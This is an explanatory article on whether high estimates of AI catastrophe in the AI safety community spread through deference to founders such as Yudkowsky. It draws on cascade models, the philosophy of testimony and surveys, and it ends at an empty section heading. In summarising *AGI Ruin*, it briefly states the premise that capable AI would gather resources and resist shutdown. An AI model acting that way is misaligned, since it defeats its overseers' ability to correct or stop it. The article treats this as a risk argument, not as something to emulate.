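# Do high estimates of AI catastrophe spread through deference? The charge, the evidence and the replies

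## What is the charge, and who makes it?

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began on internet forums, partly as a dark joke, and newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several eminent AI researchers began to warn publicly of the danger. Estimates range from almost 0 to almost 100%, and they don't all measure the same thing. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. AI researchers surveyed that year gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 14.4%, to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human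 power within 100 years.

By that measure, an estimate above about 50% is high, and one above about 95% is near-certainty. Both kinds of estimate have supporters in the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, funders and writers who work on preventing AI catastrophe. Some people who take the danger seriously argue that these supporters hold such estimates because they trusted a few founding thinkers, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, and did not check the arguments for themselves. The dispute is mostly between pessimists, who hold high estimates, and moderates, who take the risk seriously but reject such figures.

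### The founders and their institutions

Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher born in 1979, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up AI development. He came to fear that machines far more intelligent than people would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to that problem when most AI scientists ignored it. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013. Its president, Nate Soares, and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly summarizes their position. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, which became the main meeting place of the so-called rationalist community.

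The other founding figure is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to academics and technology executives. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, wrote the best-known version of the charge in his post *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He names Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularising concern about misaligned AI. He also regards the arguments in *Superintelligence* as more developed versions of Yudkowsky's, so the field's two standard sources were not fully independent.

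Money and recruits came largely through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their donations and careers. Bostrom's institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, recommended grants to MIRI of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised Garfinkel in the comments under the post, observed that effective altruists had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and counted this in Yudkowsky's favour. A sceptic can read the same shift as a founder effect, the lasting influence of a group's first members on what the group believes and works on.

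### Two posts in 2022

MIRI had grown pessimistic before the public noticed. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed, and MIRI repeated this in its 2024 strategy update. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" on LessWrong, ending with an exchange in which he half pretends that the whole essay is an April Fool's joke.

In it he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and would not try very hard. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he proposed that humanity aim instead to die with slightly more dignity, which he measured as the logarithm of its odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit, whether they go from 1:10 to 2:10 or from 1:1000 to 2:1000. On that scale, work remains worth doing even when its effect is too small to show up in a percentage. Much of the essay advises readers not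 to lie about the odds, plan around a comforting but improbable assumption, or commit extreme or unethical acts in the hope of a rescue. He gave little technical argument there for his estimate, having explained his reasons at great length elsewhere.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a systematic statement of the case, followed in June. It is Yudkowsky's list of 43 numbered points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level, will kill everyone on anything like the present course. He assumes readers already accept that a very intelligent system can have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives such a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. His central argument is that engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure with a sufficiently capable AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Methods tested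 on weak, harmless systems must therefore work the first time on dangerous ones, and he expects them to break. His standard of success is low, since he would accept an AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects that people would solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries.

### Garfinkel's claim

Garfinkel wrote most of his post after the April essay and published it in June 2022. His narrow thesis is that people estimating the risk from AI should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who has put "a large amount of time" into the question. Deference here means adopting a view, or moving towards it, because someone else holds it, regardless of the reasons that person gives. An earlier version seems to have set a lower bar. In the comments, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, quoted the sentence as covering anyone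 who "seems smart" and has spent "a reasonable amount of time" on the subject. That wording would give Yudkowsky no more weight than a bright person who had read about it for some months, while the present wording puts him level with the other veterans of the field.

Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, pointed out that many other experts are very concerned, and allowed that misaligned AI may deserve more attention than any other existential risk (a risk of extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects). He mostly left the technical arguments alone and based his case on Yudkowsky's forecasting record. He called that record mixed at best and marked by a tendency to state dramatic views with too much confidence, though he told readers that he had chosen his examples because they were bad. As a rough alternative to deferring to one person, he suggested giving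 weight to the average view of smart people who have thought about the question for a reasonable time, but warned that such a group may tend to overestimate the danger because of who joins it.

Garfinkel's own estimate at the time was a low to middle single-digit percentage chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century. He called his view volatile and the figure still extremely high. He described Yudkowsky as putting the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at virtually 100%, with no deadline. The two events differ a little, but the gap between the estimates is far too wide for that to explain.

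After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported the thesis. Yudkowsky had obvious claims to extra weight because he had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone and had devised many of the original arguments. Garfinkel had argued that Yudkowsky's record was poor without showing that this cancelled out those claims. In hindsight, he thought he should either have defended the comparison or offered the post simply as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are. This is a substantial retreat on how much weight Yudkowsky deserves, but it doesn't affect Garfinkel's view that deference to Yudkowsky, direct and indirect, shapes what many people in the community believe.

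He cared about the number because he thought an inflated estimate does harm. It can lead people to neglect other risks, including other ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and it can make members of the community anxious and alienated. It can also make the community look irrational, cultish or even threatening, which drives off people who might have worked on important problems. Some listeners dismiss a danger altogether when they hear it stated with extreme confidence. He added that nobody should misreport their level of concern for the sake of appearances.

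The effect on priorities can be large, as Shah showed. If AI will kill everyone with probability *p* whatever anyone does about pandemics, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters only in the remaining 1 − *p* of cases, so the value of that work is multiplied by 1 − *p*. At a *p* of 50%, the value halves. At 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky only second-hand, it falls ten-thousandfold. At 5%, roughly Garfinkel's figure, it hardly changes. Ngo replied that few real decisions are simple enough for one probability to settle them, and that spotting the right considerations matters more than getting the number right. Shah agreed that this is true for researchers. But a funder dividing a budget between pandemics and AI can hardly avoid this kind of calculation.

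### Two kinds of belief

Deference concerns how a person came to hold a belief, and effective altruists have a pair of terms for discussing it. In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA (2021), defined an independent impression as what a person would believe without giving any weight to the fact that others believe otherwise. An all-things-considered view gives that fact weight too. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *independent impression*, Gregory Lewis had already separated "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered" in an essay on epistemic modesty.

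Suppose a man twists his knee and judges from the pain and swelling that he has sprained it. A doctor he trusts examines the knee and tells him that a ligament is torn, but has no time to explain. The man's independent impression is still that he has a sprain, because he has learned only what the doctor thinks. His all-things-considered view is that the ligament is torn, so he should not run on it. If the doctor then shows him that the joint slides much further than the one in his good leg, his independent impression changes too, because he now has a reason he can see for himself.

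The same test applies to p(doom). Someone who arrives at 90% because Yudkowsky is clever and sounds sure has deferred to him, which isn't true of a reader who gets there because they find his argument about first attempts in *AGI Ruin* convincing. Deference can also lower an estimate. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, put his independent impression of the risk above 50% and his all-things-considered figure at 10 to 20%.

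MichaelA advises people to keep track of both their independent impression and their all-things-considered view, to say which one they are reporting, and to act on the second. This is partly to prevent information cascades, in which people copy one another's earlier conclusions and ignore their own evidence. Commenters on his post doubted that anyone can keep the two separate for long, because other people's opinions influence what feels like one's own judgement. People who give public estimates of p(doom) also rarely specify which of the two they are giving. Ngo pointed out under Garfinkel's post that this makes estimates much harder to compare. Yudkowsky may be less well calibrated than his colleagues, meaning that his stated probabilities match outcomes less well, or he may be reporting his independent impression while they report figures already adjusted towards other people's.

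### Three claims under one name

People who say that high estimates spread through deference may mean any of three things. The first is a causal claim, that high estimates became common because members of the community trusted the founders. Garfinkel made this claim cautiously, writing that excessive deference to Yudkowsky and other highly visible intellectuals "may be playing an important role", either directly or through "deference cascades", in which people defer to people who are themselves deferring. He presented this as his own impression and mentioned some worrying anecdotes without recounting them, so his claim is closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

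The evidential claim is that agreement within the community should count for little with an onlooker. If fifty people put p(doom) at 90%, and forty-nine of them took the figure from the fiftieth, the onlooker has one person's judgement to go on. Agreement is also weak evidence if the field mostly attracts people who were already alarmed, even if each of them worked through the arguments alone.

The normative claim, the one Garfinkel set out to defend, is that people should give the founders less weight. It could be sound even if nobody deferred to Yudkowsky, because a bad forecasting record would be just as bad without followers. The causal claim could also be true while the normative claim is false. The man with the injured knee is right to take the doctor's word, and if Yudkowsky's judgement were as good on AI as the doctor's is on knees, people who copied his estimate would have done well.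 Ngo came close to this position. He granted that a number of people lean too heavily on Yudkowsky, but held that most effective altruists would give him considerably more weight than they do if they deferred carefully.

None of the three claims implies that the high estimates are wrong.

### Who makes the charge

Most people who make the charge are moderates like Garfinkel, who work on the same problems as the pessimists and share some of their fears. Earlier that spring, a LessWrong user called Jotto had published a post making some of the same points, which set off its own long argument. Outsiders make the charge too, and it appeared again in press criticism of the AI safety community in 2026. Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, also makes it in *AGI Ruin*, where he complains about colleagues who notice problems only after he has pointed them out.

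Garfinkel did not blame Yudkowsky for other people's deference to him. He noted that Yudkowsky does not ask anyone to defer to him, has spent a huge amount of time explaining his views so that others can judge them, and has often warned against excessive deference. Garfinkel also thought some people were too dismissive of Yudkowsky, for instance because he lacks conventional credentials, but he had also encountered the idea that Yudkowsky is virtually the only person able to think clearly about alignment. He worried most about newcomers, who may be especially inclined to trust well-known figures and may not know how widely opinion within the field varies.

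## How can deference raise a group's estimate without new evidence?

A whole population can settle on a belief that rests on the evidence of two or three people, even if nobody is gullible. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) separately explained how this happens. Both describe people who choose one after another. Each person has some private information, sees what earlier people chose, and reasons correctly from both. At some point an information cascade begins, in which it is sensible for everyone to copy the person in front and ignore their own information, and from then on the group learns nothing more.

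### A queue of sensible people

Suppose people must choose between options A and B, one of which is better, and start with no reason to favour either. Each person gets a private clue that points to the better option two times in three. They announce their choices in turn but not their clues, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue.

The first person follows her clue, so everyone after her can tell what it was. If the second person's clue matches her choice, he makes the same choice. If his clue points the other way, the two clues cancel out and he follows his own. In both cases, everyone after him can tell what his clue was.

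Now suppose both of them chose A and the third person's clue points to B. A clue is twice as likely to point to the better option as to the worse one, so each clue doubles the odds in favour of the option it points to. Two clues for A and one for B leave odds of 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, in favour of A, so the third person chooses A. She would also have chosen A if her clue had pointed there, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, so he too chooses A whichever option his clue points to, as does everyone after him.

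If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first. So the queue moves forward in pairs until a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. They disagree in the remaining 4/9 of cases. The chance that the first pair to agree is wrong is therefore (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), which is 1 in 5.

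A longer queue doesn't help. Once a pair agrees, everyone who joins later copies, and the chance that no pair has agreed after ten people is under 2%. Yet the group as a whole has plenty of information. If 101 people with clues of the same quality voted at once, each following their own clue, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

The figure depends on how people break ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, they toss a coin. The second person's agreement then reveals less, because he may have agreed by chance, and the probability of a wrong cascade rises to 2 in 7.

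In an extreme example from Banerjee, a hundred people are choosing between two restaurants, and general opinion slightly favours A, by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one person who has heard that A is better arrives first and goes to A. The second person's information cancels hers, so he falls back on general opinion and also goes to A. All the rest follow, although between them they have overwhelming evidence for B. If the second person had gone to B, the third would have known what he had heard and gone there too, and so would everyone after. By copying, he did slightly better for himself and much worse for the 98 people behind him. Banerjee calls this harm to others a herd externality. He shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. Effective altruists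 have a similar aim when they ask one another to report independent impressions.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), with a design that matches the queue above. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The throw of a die decided which urn was used. Six students then took turns, in random order, to look privately at one ball from that urn and put it back. Each announced a guess about which urn it was, and everyone could hear the earlier guesses. A correct guess earned two dollars.

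Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the run of balls made one possible. In some of them, later players repeated an early mistake despite the evidence of their own ball. In the other 15 rounds, at least one player broke the pattern. So people copy when copying is sensible, though less reliably than the theory assumes. The students had an easier task than people judging AI risk, since they knew exactly how good everyone's clue was and the queue was only six people long. Nobody knows how reliable a given person's judgement about AI catastrophe is, and the theory gives little guidance on how people behave when they have to guess how reliable others are.

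### A slightly better leader

In this model, a better-informed founder can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first person's clue is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right two times in three. If the second person's clue disagrees with her choice, the two no longer tie. Hers is the stronger evidence, so he follows her. So does everyone else, and the whole queue is wrong whenever she is, which is 30% of the time. When her clue was no better than the rest, the queue was wrong 20% of the time. The group does worse because the second person's choice no longer reveals his clue.

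Bikhchandani and colleagues call such people fashion leaders, and think the pattern is typical of veterans who work among novices. They concede that it is often unrealistic to expect one person to settle the matter completely, and think that in practice the first mover will just have outsized influence. That is still enough to produce a founder effect. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were thinking about misaligned AI long before most of their readers, so a newcomer could reasonably assume that their judgement was better than her own. If many newcomers reason this way, the community's opinion will reflect little beyond the founders' judgement.

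### How copies turn into confidence

A cascade by itself spreads a belief without strengthening it. Someone who understands how the queue works will put the odds that it has settled on the right option at 4 to 1, whether two people or two thousand have joined. Those odds come entirely from the first agreeing pair. People become overconfident when they count the followers as extra evidence.

Suppose a person starts with a p(doom) of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She then hears that five thoughtful people have each looked into the question and come away alarmed. Suppose also that each of their judgements, taken alone, justifies doubling her odds.

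| Separate judgements she counts | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:19 | 5% |
| 1 | 2:19 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4:19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8:19 | 30% |
| 4 | 16:19 | 46% |
| 5 | 32:19 | 63% |

If all five reached their conclusions independently, her estimate should be about 63%. If four of them took their view from the fifth, she has heard only one judgement, and her estimate should be about 9.5%. She may not be able to tell which happened, because five alarmed people look much the same in both cases.

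The same mistake can compound. Suppose two colleagues both start at 5%. One finds an argument that doubles the odds and moves to 9.5%. The other hears of this, trusts her, and moves to 9.5% too. If she then notices his increase and assumes he found an argument of his own, she doubles her odds again and moves to 17%. He notices, makes the same assumption about her, and also moves to 17%. After three more rounds they are both at 63%, even though the only argument either of them found justified 9.5%. Each lost track of where the other's opinion came from, without being dishonest or especially careless.

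In that example the group ends up far more worried than anyone's independent impression warrants. Deference can also raise a group's average less dramatically, when people move part of the way towards someone more alarmed than they are. A newcomer at 5% who hears a founder's estimate of 95% and moves halfway towards it ends at 50%. If she then hears 95% from two more people who got it from the founder, and moves halfway each time, she reaches 72.5% and then nearly 84%. Averaging of this kind can never take her above the founder's figure. So if a community's estimates formed this way, the people everyone else follows should have the highest ones, whereas double counting could push followers' estimates above their leaders'.

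### What a follower's agreement is worth

Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts* (2001) that a layperson choosing between specialists who contradict each other cannot always rely on which side has more of them. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their number is no evidence that he is right, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

His proof uses the same odds as the table above. The force of the guru's opinion depends on how much likelier he is to hold it if it is true than if it is false. To add a follower's opinion, one multiplies by a second ratio:

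the chance that the follower agrees with the guru when the guru is right ÷ the chance that the follower agrees with the guru when the guru is wrong.

A blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Goldman then extends the result to followers who are not blind. Someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, whether he is right or wrong, still contributes a ratio of 1, so occasional dissent alone does not show independence. If a follower agrees 90% of the time when the guru is right and 60% of the time when he is wrong, the ratio is 1.5. In the example above, this would raise the odds from 2:19 to 3:19, and the probability from 9.5% to nearly 14%.

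Goldman describes two ways in which a person's agreement can have a ratio above 1. They may reach the belief independently, like a second eyewitness, or they may hear the first person's reasons, look for objections that person never considered, and find that the objections fail. The second way matters here because most people who worry about misaligned AI learned the arguments from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or someone who had read them. Their agreement can still be evidence, depending on whether they would have noticed if the arguments were bad.

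Goldman thinks an outsider can perhaps assume some independence among scientists, who are expected to criticise one another. But he rejects this assumption as a general rule, because people in the same field have very often absorbed the views of the same third person. He concludes that a small group's opinion can count for more than a larger group's if the small group's members are more reliable and less dependent on one another.

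Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, thinks this tradition asks for too much independence. Christensen and Lackey (2013) write in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on disagreement that she rejects the common assumption that several equally qualified people count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out her argument with a story about a student who can't do a problem in a logic exam and peeks at the answers of three equally good classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other, but the student saw Chad copy his from Beth. It seems obvious that Chad's answer should not count.

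Lackey replies that whether Chad's agreement adds anything depends on how he copied Beth. If he checked her working first, then her answer has passed a test that Anna's has not. Even if he only satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. In both cases he relied on her critically and could have disagreed, so his agreement adds something. Lackey accepts that it adds nothing if he would have copied any answer at all. But she argues that such a person is not Beth's equal as a reasoner, so no special rule is needed to discount dependent beliefs among equals.

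Barnett accepts most of this but keeps the rule. On his account, if one could have been certain beforehand that Chad would agree with Beth, their two answers count as one. If Chad might have caught a mistake, his agreement carries weight, and one can work out how much. Suppose there are two possible answers, and Beth is right five times in six, or 83% of the time. Chad checks her work, catches half of her mistakes and never rejects a right answer. When they agree, the answer is right about 91% of the time. If Chad had worked alone and been as accurate as Beth, the figure would be about 96%. His checking therefore adds a fair amount of evidence, though less than a fresh attempt would.

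Barnett's test also catches dependence between people who haven't copied each other. He imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say a chicken is male, an onlooker should be 90% confident, the same as if he had asked only one of them, because they were bound to agree even if they had never met. In the same way, a thousand readers might each work through *AGI Ruin* alone, accept its unstated assumptions about how AI systems will behave, and honestly reach the same high estimate. If one of those assumptions is false, all of their estimates will be wrong.

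Goldman, Lackey and Barnett disagree about how to define dependence, but they give much the same advice for judging how much evidence fifty high estimates provide, which is to ask what each person would have said if the founders had been mistaken. This is usually hard to tell from the estimate alone, which is a practical reason for people to say whom they are deferring to.

### What breaks a cascade

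Cascades depend on people revealing very little. In the queue, each person announces only A or B. If they announced the probability of A instead, and the first two people both had clues for A, the first would say 67% and the second 80%. A third person would say 67% with a clue for B, or 89% with a clue for A. The fourth person could therefore work out the third person's clue, and no information would be lost. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by another economist, Lee, that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one.

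Estimates of p(doom) are less prone to cascades because they are probabilities, but only if listeners can work out what went into each number. A figure of 60% might be one person's independent impression, or an impression of 5% that has moved most of the way towards a friend's 90%. Many of the decisions that show what people think are also closer to a choice between two options, such as whether to leave a job for AI safety research or which research programme to join.

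Giving reasons helps even more than giving probabilities. If everyone in the queue could see the earlier clues, enough contrary evidence would eventually change the group's view. The main mismatch between the simple model and the AI safety community is that the community publishes its reasons, at great length. The model fits better for members who see the conclusions but lack the time or training to judge the arguments, and who learn little more from a long technical essay than that its author is worried.

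Good private evidence can also break a cascade. Once the queue has settled on A at odds of 4 to 1, anyone whose own clue points to B and is more than 80% reliable should choose B. People further back will take notice if they know how good the clue is, so a well-informed latecomer can overturn a cascade that a fashion leader started. Public news can break a cascade too. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues studied, one public clue weaker than a single person's private one is enough to make people consult their own information again, even after millions have copied. They calculated that a queue of a thousand people whose clues are right 75% of the time settles on the right option 81% of the time without public news. An average of one public clue raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

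A cascade is brittle in this way because later followers add no evidence to it. Conformity that rests on punishing dissenters, by contrast, gets harder to break as the group grows. A cascade may have broken in a New Mexico village where 84 growers were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. None of them planted it in 1945 and 60% did in 1947, but only 3% did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The growers could test the corn by eating it, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction that directly. The evidence that might correct a mistaken p(doom) has to be indirect, and people who disagree about the risk often disagree about what that evidence means.

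### The same process can make an estimate too low

The model applies equally to alarm and reassurance. If the first two clues happen to be reassuring, everyone after them will be reassured, and with the clues used above they will be wrong one time in five. Double counting can also make an estimate too low. If five people each independently halved the odds, a starting estimate of 5% would fall to about 0.16%. If four of them had copied the fifth, it should fall only to about 2.6%, so someone who counted the copies as separate judgements would reach an estimate about sixteen times too low.

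Deference can also lower a group's estimate, and the example Bikhchandani and colleagues use to introduce their idea works only in that direction. A journal's referee learns that another journal has already rejected a paper, which makes him more likely to reject it. The referee at the next journal learns of two rejections and is more likely still to reject it. A good paper may never be published because its first referee misjudged it. Acceptances can't build up in the same way, because the first one ends the process. For years after 2000, most AI scientists ignored the danger that worried Yudkowsky. A student who joined the field then, felt uneasy, and saw that none of her professors did had the same reason to set aside her own judgement as a newcomer to LessWrong who finds that everyone there expects catastrophe.

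## Who in the AI safety community defers, and to whom?

The best direct evidence comes from a survey on a related question, when powerful AI will arrive. In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, the community's term for forecasts of that date. Anyone who relied on an independent impression could answer "myself". Ninety-one people replied.

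Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each given at least twice as often as any other. In a long report that the community calls "bio anchors", Cotra had used comparisons with the human brain to estimate when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI; Christiano; Yudkowsky; and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Each of these four had at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Clarke also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order a little but not the broad picture.

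Yudkowsky mattered to these respondents but did not dominate. They named Cotra at least twice as often, and each could name her only once, so at most 45 of the 91 can have put him in their top three. The true number was probably well below that, because he could have reached 45 only if nearly everyone had named Cotra. Bostrom, the other founder, was in neither of the leading groups.

Clarke thought some of these people held highly correlated views because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so he also counted Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report as one cluster, and Yudkowsky and MIRI as another. He counted Kokotajlo separately, though a LessWrong commenter remembers Kokotajlo saying in a 2022 talk that he stood on Cotra's shoulders.

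Judging by Christiano's figures, anyone who also followed the Open Philanthropy cluster on p(doom) would probably have given an estimate well below near-certainty. But the ranking may not carry over from timelines to p(doom). Cotra was an obvious person to follow on timelines because she had published one of the most detailed forecasts of when transformative AI would come. Yudkowsky had written far more than most about whether humanity would survive it, so someone could easily follow her on timelines and him on survival.

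### How far to trust the answers

More people answered "myself" than Clarke had expected. He wondered whether people with views of their own had been more eager to reply, since it is "cool" to have them. A commenter thought that anonymity would not remove the bias, because people dislike admitting even to themselves that they have no view of their own, and suggested that Clarke had found out whom people claim to defer to. Clarke also conceded that the boundary between deferring and having an independent impression is vague. Nobody has settled how much someone must check another person's argument before their impression counts as independent, and respondents may have drawn the line in different places.

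One LessWrong reader couldn't remember whether they had answered "inside view" but thought it likely. In hindsight, they described that view as a mix of confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, an unprincipled weighing of those people's forecasts, and intuitions absorbed from the surrounding group. Cotra had said 2040 or 2050, Kokotajlo had said five or seven years, and the vibes had "trickled down". The reader would have given both forecasts less weight if they had just come across them for the first time. If the reader did answer "inside view", Clarke's tally counts them as an independent thinker.

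Clarke had also expected respondents to name a narrower range of people. He suspected that some of the people named less often defer to the popular ones, which would mean more deference than the tally shows. The people named most often can defer too. Cotra has since written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the abilities and risks of advanced AI. She thinks they understand the conceptual arguments as well as she does and have much more practical experience with the latest systems. Anyone who still defers to Cotra on timelines is therefore partly deferring to them.

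Ngo had described one way such chains form in his comments on Garfinkel's post. People who choose whom to trust by their clean forecasting records tend to favour those who publish all-things-considered views, which already contain other people's opinions. They end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, while the people who do the original thinking in public lose influence.

Clarke thought his respondents probably did not represent forum users in general, let alone the people whose decisions depend on timelines. He did not ask how much weight they gave each person, or why. Other groups weigh the sources differently. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave more weight than these respondents did to the forecasting website Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and less to Cotra. Clarke's respondents gave surprisingly little weight to surveys of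 AI experts. He was glad, because many of those experts had given inconsistent answers and their work does not train them to forecast.

No comparable survey seems to exist for p(doom). *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports estimates of existential risk collected before a meeting of such leaders in February 2026. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, but the organisers did not ask whose judgement those estimates rested on. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, recommended memos by central members of the group, and then reported what the group agreed on. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. That doesn't remove the problem of selection, which directly affects the risk estimates. The organisers warn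 in their report that the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve dedicated attention.

### Clarke's proposal

Clarke (2022) launched his survey with *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, which asked people to say whose views their timelines rest on. He suspected that few people who state a timeline have formed an independent impression of it. Listeners then treat every stated date as a separate judgement, when the whole community's knowledge may come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He worried that this double counting would make people overconfident, and that small groups would converge on a date just because their members talk mostly to one another. People who never explain how they defer also never have to check whether their method makes sense.

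Clarke asked people to say whom they defer to on AI timelines, and how, and to ask the same of anyone who gives them a timeline. In one of his model answers, the speaker has put her own numbers into the bio anchors framework after half an hour's reflection and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether she accepts all its assumptions. Another speaker defers to Cotra because Cotra seems to have thought about the question most. A third has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to. Clarke suspected that discussions of p(doom) would benefit from the same clarity. Someone who says "60%, but 10% before I heard what Soares thinks" tells the listener how much of the estimate comes from Soares and so shouldn't count as new evidence.

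The proposal relies on people knowing when they are deferring. A commenter pointed out that someone who hears "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may believe the reasons persuaded them when they actually trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. Clarke did not count being persuaded by an argument as deference, but that distinction doesn't help someone who can't tell which of the two has happened.

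Another commenter suggested an experiment that would avoid self-report. Researchers would ask people for their probability of some claim, show them the estimate of a specialist, a professor in another field or a layperson, and ask again. They could then compare the change with the result of multiplying the two people's odds. By this rule, a person at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, who learns that someone else is at 90%, or 9 to 1, should move to 9 to 4, which is 69%. The rule is suitable when the other person has separate evidence, but applying it to a friend who had read the same essays would count the same evidence twice.

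### Where people say their views came from

People who ask the question Clarke recommends may not get an answer. One commenter under his proposal had spent the previous year asking people, mostly online, whom they were relying on for their timelines. Many ignored the question, and others said they had just heard a lot of people saying it. The commenter also remembered more than a dozen people predicting in 2018 that AI was about to pass some threshold. They had heard this from smart people they trusted, a couple of whom had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The commenter had forgotten what the threshold was, but remembered that AI passed it about a year later. The dozen predictions added little evidence beyond Hassabis's own.

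In 2025 a LessWrong writer argued that many people with short timelines, who expect powerful AI within a few years, can recite good reasons for their belief but played no part in working them out, and picked them up only after they already held the belief. Another user objected that it is normal to learn arguments from other people, and that most of his own views began as someone else's ideas, which he then thought about and judged to be true. The first writer replied that people who have done the checking can, in conversation, discuss examples that stand up to questioning and name the problems they find open, and that many believers in short timelines can't. This test is close to Goldman's condition that a follower's agreement counts only if the follower would have noticed a bad argument. But the writer's evidence is his impression of his acquaintances, and he was already sceptical of their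 conclusion.

He also gave an example of the belief's practical effect. He had talked to more than five funders about research on enhancing human intelligence, a slow project that might help people cope with AI later, and all of them said timelines were too short for it to matter.

In March 2026, a LessWrong writer admitted more frankly to deferring. The writer had reasoned that many people were smarter, better informed and thousands of hours ahead, and had asked what the odds were of forming a more correct view than Kokotajlo or Cotra. The writer had therefore considered, half-jokingly, assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result. Kokotajlo and Cotra had also been two of the most popular names in Clarke's survey, more than three years earlier.

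The author later decided that this had been a mistake. Someone who copies a date can't tell how new evidence should change it, and choosing which experts to defer to already takes judgement. Surveys and prediction markets are only as reliable as their participants are independent, even though they look like a neutral alternative. The author therefore stopped theorising about whom to trust and studied the subject instead. The post advises people to defer carefully, which requires understanding why the experts believe what they do.

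Some people now label their estimates roughly as MichaelA and Clarke recommended. *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, urges people to plan for a wide range of arrival dates. One commenter on the essay gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter said these figures were fairly close to a view formed without deference, and were presented that way "to avoid deference cascades". Taking other people's opinions into account would make the commenter's distribution a little wider and the median later. The commenter still found it hard to separate the independent view from deference, having formed it by talking to many different people.

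### The reaction to "Death With Dignity"

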